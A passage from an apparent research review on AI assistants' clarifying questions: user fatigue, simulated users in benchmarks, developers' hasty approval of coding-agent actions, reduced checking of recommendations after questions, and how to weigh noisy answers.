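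Almost all of this came from avoidable questions. The judge's ratings of question value alone picked out the more tiring conversation 74% of the time. Ratings of reading effort alone did so 57% of the time, which could be chance. However, the paired conversations typically differed by only 0.1 units in reading effort, compared with 0.7 in avoidability, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect of confusing wording.

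In the other 60 pairs, one conversation had more questions. The annotators said its questions were the greater burden 91% of the time, but they found that conversation more tiring overall only 62% of the time.

The annotators read conversations between agents and simulated customers but never had to answer questions themselves, so their judgments show which exchanges look tiresome to an observer. If Krosnick's account of motivation is right, Dana may well answer carelessly after the assistant asks for something she has already told it. Zhang and colleagues could not test this because their simulated customers had no motivation that repeated questions could reduce.

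### Training with users who run out of patience

Better questions might achieve what a strict limit on their number can't. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask them. They started with very detailed descriptions of photographs and made each into a request by removing between 1 and 15 details. One request mentions a yellow caution sign on a pole but not the horse and buggy painted on it. The model sees only the request, questions a simulated user who has the full description, and then writes its own description of the photograph. Its reward in training is the share of the missing details it recovers.

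Some simulated users were patient and answered everything. The impatient ones stopped at a random point:

chance of stopping after b questions or fewer = (b/B)^1.5

B is the number of questions the assistant may ask. If B is 10, the user has a 3% chance of stopping after the first question and a 35% chance of stopping by the fifth. Only 15% of users answer all ten, and the average user answers about six and a half. The program draws the stopping point before the conversation begins, so asking better questions can't keep the user answering for longer.

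In the main test, the assistant could ask one question for each missing detail:

| Assistant | Details recovered, patient users | Details recovered, impatient users |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.7% | about 28% |
| Trained with patient users | 78.2% | 69.1% |
| Trained with impatient users | 76.4% | 65.9% |

The untrained assistant recovered 14.8% by guessing alone. Asking questions roughly doubled that, but it did no better with patient users than with impatient ones, so the extra answers did not help. The trained assistants, by contrast, recovered around 10 percentage points less when users left early. Even so, an assistant that asked good questions of impatient users recovered more than twice as much as one that asked poor questions of patient users.

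Training with impatient users didn't prepare the assistant for them, although Pranav M R and colleagues had expected the assistant to learn to ask the most valuable questions first. The reward may explain this, because it counted every missing detail equally, whether it was the horse and buggy or the weathering on the sign. An assistant rewarded as much for asking about the river view as about the knee has little reason to ask about the knee first.

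The trained assistants were also poor at deciding when to stop asking questions. When they could choose, they asked fewer and recovered 7 to 13 points less.

### What real people did with the better questions

Pranav M R and colleagues then tested the untrained assistant and the one trained with patient users on 76 people. Each person saw a photograph, wrote a request for a matching picture, answered up to 15 questions, and could stop whenever they liked. The system drew the picture once, at the end, and people expected a bonus for a close match.

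| Average per picture | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

The trained assistant's pictures and descriptions were closer to the originals, even though people answered 43% fewer questions. People also finished sooner, but they read and wrote 37% more words, because each question was about 21 words longer and the answers were longer too. Whether this was less of a burden depends on whether one measures it by questions, time or words, and people were not asked how tired they felt.

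Users also stopped sooner with the assistant that asked better questions, which we wouldn't expect if they stopped at random. Pranav M R and colleagues suspect that people stop when they feel they have said enough. If so, designers can't rely on a fixed number of questions that people will answer.

People also hedged more with the untrained assistant, writing things like "Im not sure but maybe the left", though they had the photograph in front of them throughout. Poor questions may simply have been harder to answer. The study could have used the photographs to count wrong answers, but it reports only how well the results matched. It also gave people a fixed target, so it can't show what happens when a question like the one about the river view creates the preference.

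### Users who never answer wrongly

The simulated users in both studies can hold back information, and some can leave, but none is supposed to answer wrongly. Pranav M R and colleagues instruct theirs to answer truthfully from the full description, and the customers in Zhang and colleagues' study must never make anything up. In both studies, a simulated user says it has no preference if the description doesn't settle a question, which happened in about one answer in six.

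No simulated user in either study is instructed to grow careless, agree too readily or change its mind. The cost measure couldn't detect such answers anyway, because the judge scores each question before seeing the reply.

These tests therefore treat questions only as a burden on the user. When every answer is true, one more should not leave an agent knowing less, so a limit can only lighten that burden by giving up reward. With real people, a limit could reduce reward by less, or even increase it. If a tired user's seventh answer is often wrong and the agent believes it, stopping at six would save effort and improve the result. Even if answers don't get worse, ordinary mistakes make each one less informative, so the agent loses less by going without it. The loss of 2.8 points with a limit of three may thus be an overestimate for real users, but it could be an underestimate if they reveal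 less than the simulated users do.

Agents can still mishandle correct answers. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate apps for simulated users, describes agents that received a correct answer and then broke one of the original requirements. Others asked several questions at once and matched the answers to the wrong questions. Such mix-ups are another reason to be wary of bundling questions, although both kinds of mistake are the agents' own, and better models should make fewer of them.

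### Simulated users with human faults

Benchmark developers usually regard a wrong answer from a simulated user as a defect. *AppWorld-UL* reviewed 312 replies, found four incorrect ones, and took this 1.3% error rate as a sign that the simulation was reliable. People who searched for products through yes/no questions answered incorrectly about 12% of the time.

*Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) examines simulated users that sometimes skip a step, attempt tasks in the wrong order, or settle for their second choice too early. This drift looks like a person changing their mind. With a standard simulator, 137 of 500 conversations failed, and drift of this kind accounted for half of the deviations. An improved simulator reduced the failures to 34. Correcting the drift makes sense for a benchmark, since an assistant shouldn't be marked down for its test user's confusion.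 But real users also lose track, and an assistant exposed only to the improved simulator gets no practice handling this behavior.

Other projects deliberately add faults to their simulated users. The simplest is a fixed share of wrong answers, which Zou and Kanoulas used in their early product search simulations. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) includes an impatient user who answers clarifying questions as briefly as possible or brushes them off with "just guess" or "pick one". This is close to satisficing, but as with "don't know", the assistant can at least see that information is missing. Another simulated user makes a typo in about one word in five, which makes the answers harder to read but not false.

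The default user in *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out everyday tasks, comes closer to acquiescence. This user is "lazy, passive" and may correct the agent but doesn't have to. When in doubt, it stays silent or gives a short acknowledgement. An agent could therefore misunderstand the request, mention its interpretation in passing, and hear no objection. People in the NORC experiment similarly let wrong interpretations stand.

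Users can also be sincerely mistaken. In *UserSWE* (2026), simulated users report software faults to a coding agent. Some open with a wrong diagnosis, and others describe the symptoms only vaguely. The researchers designed these characters themselves but took their frequencies from real sessions, which is a good way to keep implausibly difficult users from dominating the benchmark. Because a diagnosis is a claim about a program, the agent can test it by running the code, but it has no such test for what Dana says she wants.

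Comparisons with real people suggest that ordinary simulated users make an agent's work too easy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that 15.3% of people's messages were short, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. One simulator also included almost twice as many order numbers and similar identifiers per message as people did. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) attributes the errors in each conversation to the agent or the user. Users were responsible for 62% of the errors when they were real people, but only 40% when they were simulated.

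Simulated users also disagree for different reasons than real users do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) found that people push back more when an assistant challenges them. They were defending a position, while the study's main simulator, a GPT model, mostly disputed what it judged to be false and otherwise restated or reinterpreted its request. Some newer simulators, including those based on Claude, came closer to the human pattern, so a test result may depend on which model plays the user.

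A simulated user written to be lazy or mistaken still differs from a tired person, whose answers change as the questions go on. Researchers could simulate that change using figures from the experiments on people. The simulated user might accept most wrong readings of its words, raise its budget after hearing a high price, and pick answers at random slightly more often with each question. The right rates for a conversation with an assistant are unknown, so a sensible test would try several. If unlimited questions still beat a limit of three at high error rates, designers could worry less about corrupted answers.

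### Permission to act

Limits on optional questions don't cover the requests an agent is required to make. Many of these are for permission, such as a confirmation before the agent cancels a booking. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents made about 3.4 required requests per session on top of the 2.84 optional ones. If each required request also counts as one unit of burden, a limit of one optional question reduces the total burden by 38% instead of 73%, and a limit of three reduces it by 17% instead of 36%.

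Programmers now get many permission requests from coding agents, which ask before they run commands, open files or install software. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use such agents. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 36% for access to the internet and outside services, and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

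Developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote were only slightly less likely than the rest to often approve some type of action without a close look (61% versus 67%). Knowing the risks didn't seem to help either. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who weren't. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the gap remained when Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents.

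Quick approvals can be reasonable. A developer who has seen the same harmless command fifty times doesn't need to study it again. Some developers may also rely on watching the agent and interrupting it. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's usage records, in which experienced users of its coding agent more often turned on automatic approval and more often interrupted the agent.

Half of the survey's respondents admitted that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand, and developers who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to say so. This weak correlation is the survey's closest evidence that more requests cause people to look less closely, but it doesn't show causation. Wu and colleagues list the causal claim as a hypothesis for others to test.

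The developers' answers may also have been careless. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203. They discarded 251 mainly because people had finished too fast. One discarded answer began "A strong survey response would be:", apparently pasted from a chatbot. Some of the discarded submissions were probably made just to collect the six-dollar payment. But if people who rush through questionnaires also rush through approval requests, removing them makes developers look more careful than they are.

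Developers seemed to welcome another kind of question, with 57% wanting the agent to check with them when instructions were ambiguous. The most common reason for interrupting an agent was that it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% had stepped in because it was about to run a risky command. The survey didn't measure how carefully developers answer an agent's questions about what they want, so those answers may be hasty too.

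However, approving an action may take more care than stating a preference. People can state a preference by consulting their own wishes, but to approve an action, as Wu and colleagues point out, they have to predict its effects, often in the middle of other work. If the assistant asks Dana, "Shall I book the non-refundable room?", she has to work out what she would lose if her mother's knee got worse. Asking "Would you pay 40 euros more to be able to cancel?" puts the same decision in terms she can judge.

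A careless approval lets one action through, and the harm may be immediate and permanent. A careless statement of preference may do no harm at first, but the assistant can store it and apply it to every later booking. The risk is greater if the assistant treats approvals as preferences. Dana may approve ten non-refundable rooms over two years because she wants to finish booking, and the assistant could then conclude that she doesn't care about being able to cancel.

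## After the questions: users who check the result less

Dana can also tell the assistant what she wants by correcting its plan. If she says at the start that her mother can't manage stairs and the draft still includes a hotel with two flights, she can object. A correction can make up for a missing question or a careless answer, but only if Dana reads the plan closely enough to see what is wrong. Zheng and colleagues tested whether answering questions first changes how closely people check the result.

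### Two questions and a planted fault

The 180 participants each worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat in Chicago or planning a night in New York. Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a stated requirement with an open preference. In the smart lock task, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could prefer to install it themselves or to pay someone to do it.

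Half the participants got a recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences, covering two of the three parts, and the recommendation followed their answers. Each recommendation had about 200 words, with one paragraph per part. In two of each person's three recommendations, the researchers planted a paragraph that broke a stated requirement. For example, someone who wanted to fit the lock themselves might read that they could, using a bracket that takes two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so people could find the fault by comparing them with the text.

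Participants then marked any paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote what they would ask the assistant, or accepted the whole recommendation as it was.

| | No questions | Two questions | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 80.7 s | 55.0 s | Yes |
| Average time deciding what to change | 81.0 s | 60.4 s | Yes |
| Accepted unchanged: all | 46% | 60% | Yes |
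| Accepted unchanged: correct | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Accepted unchanged: faulty | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Opened a source | 46% | 37% | No |
| Named the fault in a request | 38% | 30% | No |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed the fault | 50% | 40% | No |

Some of the extra acceptance is helpful, because people who accept a correct recommendation avoid an unnecessary revision. Both groups also accepted correct recommendations more often than faulty ones, by 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them. So the questions made people more likely to accept either kind, but didn't clearly make them worse at telling the two apart. Explanations can have a similar effect. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a research review, describes an experiment in which explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers.

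The size of the harm is uncertain because some of the results could be due to chance. Fewer people named the fault after answering questions, but the 8-point difference is too small to be sure of in a study of this size. The result for sources matters less, because the sources agreed with the recommendations and people could find the fault without opening them.

### Faults in the topics people had been asked about

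Each person who answered questions saw one fault in a part that a question had covered and another in the part that no question had covered. Neither fault contradicted their answers. This comparison gave the clearest sign of harm:

| | Fault in a topic asked about | Fault in the other topic | No questions at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole recommendation | 60% | 43% | 39% |
| Left the faulty paragraph unchanged | 72% | 59% | 57% |
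| Named the fault in a request | 23% | 37% | 38% |

People who had answered questions accepted more faults than those who had not, mostly in the topics that the questions had covered. When the fault was in a topic the questions had not covered, the two groups responded much alike. The differences between the two kinds of fault were statistically significant.

Questions about something close to Dana's real requirement are the risky ones. Suppose the assistant asks whether she wants a quiet street or a central one, and she chooses quiet. It then recommends a hotel that is on a quiet street but has two flights of stairs. She sees that the hotel matches her answer and may not check for a lift.

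### Why people might check less

Zheng and colleagues propose that people check less because they feel understood. People use questions and answers to establish that they understand each other well enough to go on, which linguists call grounding. Once the assistant has asked about the installation and used the answer, that part of the task may seem settled, even though the answer covered who would fit the lock but not when it would arrive.

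The ratings fit this account. On a 7-point scale, people who had answered questions gave the assistant 5.4 for understanding what mattered to them, compared with 4.9 in the other group. They were also more satisfied and felt less need to double-check its recommendations (5.1 versus 5.7). Their general trust in the assistant was not clearly higher, which suggests they considered this task settled rather than thinking the assistant was more reliable. But when asked directly, 81% of them agreed that the questions had made them trust the final response more.

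But people may have felt understood because they got better recommendations. When the assistant hadn't asked about a preference, the computer picked an option at random. People who had answered questions therefore got an average of about 2.5 paragraphs out of 3 that suited them, compared with about 1.5 for everyone else. They had less to correct and made fewer requests based on taste (11% of recommendations, compared with 19%). Requests of any kind fell from 54% to 40%, so better recommendations could explain a good part of the drop.

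Better service could also explain the difference between topics. When someone had answered a question about a topic, the paragraph on that topic always followed their choice, while the other paragraph did so only half the time. People may look harder at a paragraph that doesn't suit them and so find the fault in it. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of being asked from that of being served better, and they suspect that both contributed.

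An experimenter could separate them by having all users state the same preferences, half on a form before meeting the assistant and half in reply to its questions. Both groups would then get equally well-fitted recommendations. If the users the assistant questioned still checked theirs less, the conversation itself would be responsible.

Fatigue is an unlikely cause. People answered only six questions in a study that typically took 17 minutes, and only 17% said that answering took much effort. Tired people should also have missed faults in every topic, not mainly in those they had been asked about. Familiarity better explains the shorter reading times, since people had already thought about two of the topics and could take in the text faster. But it doesn't as easily explain why they felt less need to double-check.

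### Tailored replies when everyone has answered the same questions

Two other experiments come closer to isolating the effect of personalisation, because all their participants answered the same questions and only the assistant's replies differed. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three drug companies as investments, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then ranked them again. Everyone had filled in a questionnaire about their circumstances, values and personality. For half of them, the AI tied its arguments to facts such as their job or income, but it used the same evidence about the companies for both groups.

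Tailored arguments raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35% to 59% and moved people closer to the AI's ranking. As in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, trust didn't clearly change, and neither did ratings of the AI's correctness or intelligence, but people said they felt more influenced. Being asked questions can't explain the difference, so a tailored reply can affect decisions by itself.

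Every ranking was defensible, so this experiment doesn't show that tailoring makes people overlook mistakes. The effect appeared only in the rankings. When people rated how likely they were to invest in each company, their ratings moved towards the AI's favourite by the same amount with or without tailoring.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found less cause for concern. Its 992 participants completed an intake survey and then, on five consecutive days, talked to a language model about their relationships. The model received no information about some participants, a summary of the survey for others, and summaries of earlier conversations for the rest. At the end, they all listed unusual uses for a paperclip with the help of 20 AI suggestions, 10 of which were impossible, such as slicing a loaf of bread.

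People with a personalised model felt that it knew them much better, but they accepted only 0.1 to 0.2 more of the impossible suggestions than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data are hard to reconcile with an increase of much more than half a suggestion. On the first day, people with a personalised model were less inclined than the others to follow its advice, perhaps because it seemed presumptuous.

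So feeling known doesn't make people careless about everything. The paperclip suggestions were the same for everyone and unrelated to what people had told the model. In that way they resemble a fault in a topic the assistant never asked about, where Zheng and colleagues also found little change. Both results are consistent with people becoming less careful mainly where they can see that the assistant has used what they said.

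Conversation may have some effect too. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people found conversations with a language model substantially more persuasive than a fixed hint that only stated an answer. But conversations also contain explanations and replies to objections, so this doesn't show that being asked questions is persuasive.

Feeling understood is a poor guide to how accurate an assistant is. *PAIR* (2026) tested an agent that estimates people's emotions as they talk, and 14 participants said they valued its clarifying and follow-up questions. The average rating for its understanding was 5.45 out of 7, but the ratings had little to do with how accurate its numerical estimates were. Participants never saw those estimates and judged only how the conversation felt.

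### What an assistant can learn from silence

If Dana accepts the plan without comment, an assistant that learns from her behaviour may record that she likes the hotel. *Promptile* (2026), for example, describes a system that suggests reusable pieces of prompts, records whether people accept, reject, replace or revise them, and adjusts its later suggestions accordingly. Learning this way spares the user further questions, but the system has to interpret acceptance correctly.

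Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study how to train a model on signals like copying an answer. They treat copying as the product of two things, each of which is either 1 or 0:

copied = liked × acted

People don't always copy an answer they like, so the absence of a copy is ambiguous. They also copy some kinds of answer more readily than others. The method corrects for both problems, but its formula treats every copy as proof that the person liked the answer. The tests couldn't reveal a problem with this assumption because they used copies generated from the same formula.

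The formula can hold if "liked" means being pleased at the time. It fails if it means getting what one asked for, since people who had answered questions accepted 52% of the recommendations that broke a requirement. To see how little an acceptance then tells an assistant, suppose that it writes 1,000 plans and 100 of them break a requirement. At the rates for people who had answered questions, users accept 684 of the 900 sound plans and 52 of the 100 faulty ones:

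share of accepted plans that are faulty = 52 ÷ (684 + 52) = 7%

The user's acceptance has lowered the chance of a fault only from 10% to 7%. The chance is 8% if all the faults are in topics the assistant asked about, and 6% if they are all in other topics.

Without any questions, the overall figure is also about 7%, so questions hardly change the value of each acceptance. But they produce more acceptances and fewer corrections. A correction such as "No stairs, please" gives the assistant a reusable requirement that it would otherwise have to guess. If designers reward an assistant for every accepted plan, asking two questions would raise its score on faulty plans by 13 percentage points, so it could learn to ask questions even when they don't improve the plan.

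Users may also leave text unchanged despite having doubts about it. At the end of the study, Zheng and colleagues explained each fault and asked whether people had noticed it. Those who said they had only suspected a problem had left the faulty paragraph unchanged 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing (92%). People who said they had noticed the specific fault had left it unchanged in 24% of cases. Some may have decided that it didn't matter, and others may have wrongly remembered noticing it after hearing the explanation.

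In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), whether people checked a chatbot's answers depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots. Some checked regardless of the answer, and others trusted by default. An assistant would therefore need to know how often Dana usually objects before it could infer much from her silence.

The assistant could also track what Dana looks at. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) trained language models on where people pointed their mouse as they read. This data might show that Dana skipped a paragraph, but not that she read it and missed the stairs. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who had answered questions spent about as long on faulty recommendations as on correct ones.

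Corrections are more informative than silence, but they don't always improve the result. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) found that people who helped an agent plan everyday tasks could repair flawed plans but sometimes made good ones worse. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the feedback in people's follow-up messages improved language models on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

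### From a planted fault to Dana's plan

Dana might check more carefully than the participants did, because their requirements were not their own and they didn't have to live with the lock. She also knows her mother's knee better than they knew requirements they had just read. But the participants were experienced and had only a short text to check, and two out of three recommendations had faults, which should have kept them alert. A four-day itinerary is much longer, and if faults are rare, Dana has less reason to look for them.

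Factual errors are probably even harder to spot than the broken requirements in the experiment. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement, but only one identified a false statement that contradicted the sources. Many mistakes in a real plan would be factual errors, such as a wrong opening time.

Nobody has tested how acceptance changes as the number of questions rises. If each question makes people check its topic less carefully, eight questions could cover nearly the whole plan and leave few parts that Dana still checks with her usual care. This is speculation from an experiment with only two questions per task, but if it is right, asking more questions could do harm even when users aren't tired and answer correctly.

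Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants check their work most thoroughly in the parts they have asked about, and show users which requirements they have checked and which they have only assumed. They also suggest asking users to compare the result with a specific requirement, although they tested none of these ideas. For example, the assistant could point out the two flights of stairs and ask whether Dana would prefer a hotel with a lift. A general question such as "Does everything look right?" would be a poor choice because people agree so readily.

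## What bad answers do to an inferred preference, and how to detect them

Suppose Dana does not want guided tours. The assistant asks about them three times, in different words and at different points in the dialogue. Each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and the assistant goes with the majority. It reaches the wrong conclusion only if at least two answers are wrong:

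3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

It then asks twice more, after Dana has stopped reading the questions properly, and takes the majority of all five answers.

| The two extra answers | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| As careful as the first three | 0.9% |
| Random | 8.2% |
| Automatic "yes" | 27.1% |

Random answers cause most of their errors when Dana has made one mistake in her three careful answers, which happens 24.3% of the time. In a quarter of those cases, both random answers are wrong, and the three wrong answers outvote the two correct ones. If Dana instead says yes automatically, one mistake always makes the assistant wrong, so it is right only if all three careful answers are correct (0.9³ = 72.9%).

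If she did want tours, the automatic yeses would happen to be right, and the majority answer would be wrong only 0.1% of the time. Averaged over the two possibilities, the error is 13.6%, well above the 8.2% for random answers.

Careless respondents often lean towards agreeing. In *Using Markov Chains to Detect Careless Responding in Survey Research*, Biemann, Koch-Bayram and colleagues gave paid participants a deliberately tedious questionnaire, and those who clicked through it in a pattern almost always chose answers at the "agree" end. The lean was weaker in an online personality test that 874,434 people completed. Of the 1,672 who gave the same answer to all 50 items, 544 chose "agree", 341 chose "disagree" and 683 chose the midpoint.

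### Weighing answers by their quality

An assistant that knows the two extra answers are worthless can ignore them and stay at 2.8%. More generally, it should weight each answer according to its error rate. An answer with error rate e multiplies the odds of the preference it indicates by (1 − e)/e. This factor is 9 for an answer that is wrong 10% of the time, 3 for one that is wrong 25%, and 1 for a random answer, which leaves the odds unchanged.

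Two answers with a 25% error rate therefore count for as much as one with a 10% error rate (3 × 3 = 9). A 25% error rate is also the break-even point for a simple majority. If Dana's two extra answers are wrong more often than that, counting them equally makes the conclusion worse than leaving them out, even if they are right more often than not.

Mistaking automatic answers for careful ones also makes the assistant too confident. If Dana's three careful answers are yes, yes and no, the odds are 9 to 1 that she wants tours. Two more yeses, given automatically, should not change those odds. An assistant that treats them as careful puts the odds at 729 to 1 and has little reason to check with her before it books.

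Repetition has the same effect when Dana's errors are not independent. If she thinks "tour" means a coach trip, she will misunderstand the question every time, and three matching answers provide no more evidence than one. Saracay and colleagues describe a session in which GPT-5.2 asked a simulated dress shopper 20 questions and confirmed several times that she wanted no pockets. An assistant that counted each confirmation as new evidence would become far too sure of her preference.

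Even an assistant that weighs every answer correctly can infer a preference less accurately after asking more questions, if the extra questions make the other answers worse. Suppose a five-question dialogue annoys Dana, and she answers all five less carefully than she would have answered three. If her error rate rises from 10% to more than about 15%, the majority of her five answers is less accurate than the majority of three would have been. That would be a large rise for such a short dialogue, judging by the 1 to 3 points projected from the Canadian finance questions.

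So extra answers harm the inference when the assistant misjudges their quality or when asking for them makes Dana's other answers worse. Otherwise, their only downside is the effort Dana puts into answering.

### Mistaking a bias for random error

An assistant that knows some answers are wrong can still infer the wrong preference if it misjudges how they go wrong. Suppose that when Dana means yes, she says yes 95% of the time, but when she means no, she still says yes 40% of the time. Her yes is weak evidence (95/40, or about 2.4 to 1), while her no is strong evidence (60/5, or 12 to 1). If she answers yes, yes and no, the odds are about 2 to 1 that she means no. An assistant that knows her average error rate, 22.5%, but assumes that both kinds of error are equally common would put the odds at 3.4 to 1 that she means yes.

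*Human irrationality* (2021) found a similar problem when a learner used simulated people's actions to infer what they wanted. The learner did very badly if it assumed that people make only random mistakes when they had a systematic bias, such as looking only a short way ahead. In many cases it did much better if it assumed the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves a more optimistic result. Under mild assumptions about how people behave, the error in the inferred preference grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. The two results are compatible, since treating a habit of saying yes as random noise is a large error in the model.

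Language models can also get the arithmetic wrong. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models generally break the rules of probability when they update their beliefs, but do much better when they can reason at length and run code. An assistant with those abilities could do all the calculations in this section, but would still need realistic error rates.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, includes a case of an agent trusting a bad answer. The agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and all four runs failed. The agent succeeded when it worked from the original request without asking. Across the benchmark, 9% of the users' answers conflicted with the task, and runs with a conflicting answer scored 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the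 others. The tasks may also have differed in difficulty, so the answers may not explain the whole gap.

More than half of the agents' 609 questions in that benchmark were about a requirement the user had already stated. An answer to such a question can confirm or contradict what the agent knows but seldom adds to it, so the agent takes a risk for little benefit. The agent in the failed runs could also have checked the answer against the website, which showed which years it covered.

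### How many questions random errors add

When errors are random and the assistant knows how common they are, they don't mislead it on average, but each answer tells it less. Information theory measures this loss in bits. One bit is what an error-free answer provides when yes and no are equally likely. If there are N equally likely products and each answer is wrong with probability p,

questions needed = log₂ N ÷ (1 − H(p))

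H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H(p) is the information lost to errors in each answer. According to *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022), when N is large, about this many questions on average are necessary and sufficient to find the target almost every time. For 1,000 products, log₂ N is about 10. The table applies the formula to error rates from the product search studies and simulations.

| Wrong answers | Information per answer | Questions needed on average, at least |
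|---|---|---|
| None | 1 bit | 10 |
| 1.5% | 0.89 bits | 11 |
| 12% | 0.47 bits | 21 |
| 17% | 0.34 bits | 29 |
| 40% | 0.03 bits | 343 |

An error rate of 12% more than doubles the number of questions needed. The last row explains why simulated searches with 40% wrong answers did no better after twenty questions than after five. Accepting less certainty reduces the number of questions only slightly. In the similar problem of finding an item's place in a sorted list, *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) shows that accepting a one-in-ten chance of failure reduces the main part of the minimum number of comparisons by only a tenth.

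Showing products while asking questions helps more. If the screen displays sixteen pictures, as in the larger 2020 product search study, the system only has to get the target into the top sixteen. That takes about 6 bits of information instead of 10, or 13 questions if 12% of the answers are wrong.

Another remedy is to ask every question three times and take the majority answer. At a 12% error rate, each majority is wrong 4% of the time. Ten different questions then require thirty in total, and all ten majorities are correct in only two-thirds of searches. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) proves that this strategy works with enough repetition, but the repeats multiply the number of questions. Asking a new question each time and keeping the products that fit most of the answers is more efficient, because later answers can expose an earlier mistake.

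These minimums assume that every question splits the remaining possibilities evenly. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, give a formula for questions that don't:

information = H(chance of hearing "yes") − H(error rate)

In a version of the game Battleship, one player asks yes/no questions about ships that only the other player can see. Even with the board in front of them, the people answering got only 92.5% of the questions right.

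Suppose one traveller in ten has trouble with stairs, half of all travellers like river views, and answers to both questions are wrong 10% of the time. The question about the view provides 0.53 bits of information, and the one about stairs only 0.21. An assistant that picked the most informative question would ask about the view first, although a wrong guess about stairs does far more damage. In Battleship too, weaker language models played only slightly better when they asked more informative questions, because they also had to turn the answers into good shots.

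### Asking Dana or guessing from other travellers

If an assistant doesn't ask about something, it has to guess, usually from what most people want. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, built a mathematical model of this choice. In the model, a user has n yes/no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes. One group might prefer museums and the other restaurants. Each preference differs from the group's usual taste with probability p. The assistant knows how large the groups are but not which one the user belongs to. It asks about k preferences, infers the likely group, and guesses the rest. With B wrong guesses, the user's benefit is

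U = n − k − B

A question therefore burdens the user as much as one correct preference helps them, so asking is worthwhile only if the answer also improves the assistant's guesses about other things.

Take ten preferences and p = 0.05. If the groups are the same size and the assistant asks nothing, it gets half the preferences wrong, so U is 5. If it asks one question and assumes the user belongs to the group that the answer suggests, it gets 90.5% of the other nine right, and U is 8.1. A second question would not improve its guesses enough to cover its cost. The best number of questions changes if 90% of users belong to one group:

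| Average benefit | No questions | One question |
|---|---|---|
| Majority user | 9.5 | 8.1 |
| Minority user | 0.5 | 8.1 |
| All users | 8.6 | 8.1 |

An assistant that maximises the average outcome across users will ask nothing. This spares nine users a question that would hardly help them, but the tenth gets a plan that is wrong in almost every respect. Dana could easily be that tenth user. Most visitors to Lisbon can climb its hills, so a plan based on what most visitors like will require her mother to climb them too.

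Park and colleagues also consider designers who give extra weight to the users who do worst. They tested this on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, treating each person's top two as liked and the rest as not liked, and counting each question as a loss equal to 0.3 of a correct guess. Four questions gave the highest average benefit, but the best number rose to nine with a strong aversion to inequality and to all ten with a still stronger one. In the two-group model, though, an extreme concern for the worst-off can bring the best number back down to zero, because every guess is always wrong for some unusual user, and questions only add to that person's burden.

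The model assumes that everyone answers truthfully, and its "noise" consists of people whose real tastes differ from their group's. Adding wrong answers makes it harder for the assistant to recognize users in the minority. Suppose 12% of answers are wrong and a user gives an answer typical of the smaller group. The chance that the user belongs to that group falls from 68% to 37%, so the assistant should still guess that the user belongs to the majority. It would need two such answers to guess the minority instead.

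In the model, answering questions is also equally burdensome for everyone, which Park and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. If Dana is typing on a phone at the airport, the best number of questions to ask her may be lower than for someone at a desk.

### Judging Dana's care from five answers

Grand and colleagues suggest that a questioner should estimate each person's error rate instead of assuming the same one for everybody. Five answers are too few for this, even if the assistant could check them, because someone who is wrong 40% of the time would still get all five right about one time in thirteen.

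Methods for training language models on human judgments estimate reliability, but they have much more data. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each person's accuracy by comparing their labels with the likely correct answers, inferred from the whole group's labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives every comparison a weight from 0 to 1, where 1 means the label matches the true preference, ½ means it is uninformative, and 0 means it is the opposite of the true preference. The method can find the doubtful comparisons only because most of the others are reliable. Nobody else can label Dana's preferences, and if her answers differ from other travellers', she may just have different tastes.

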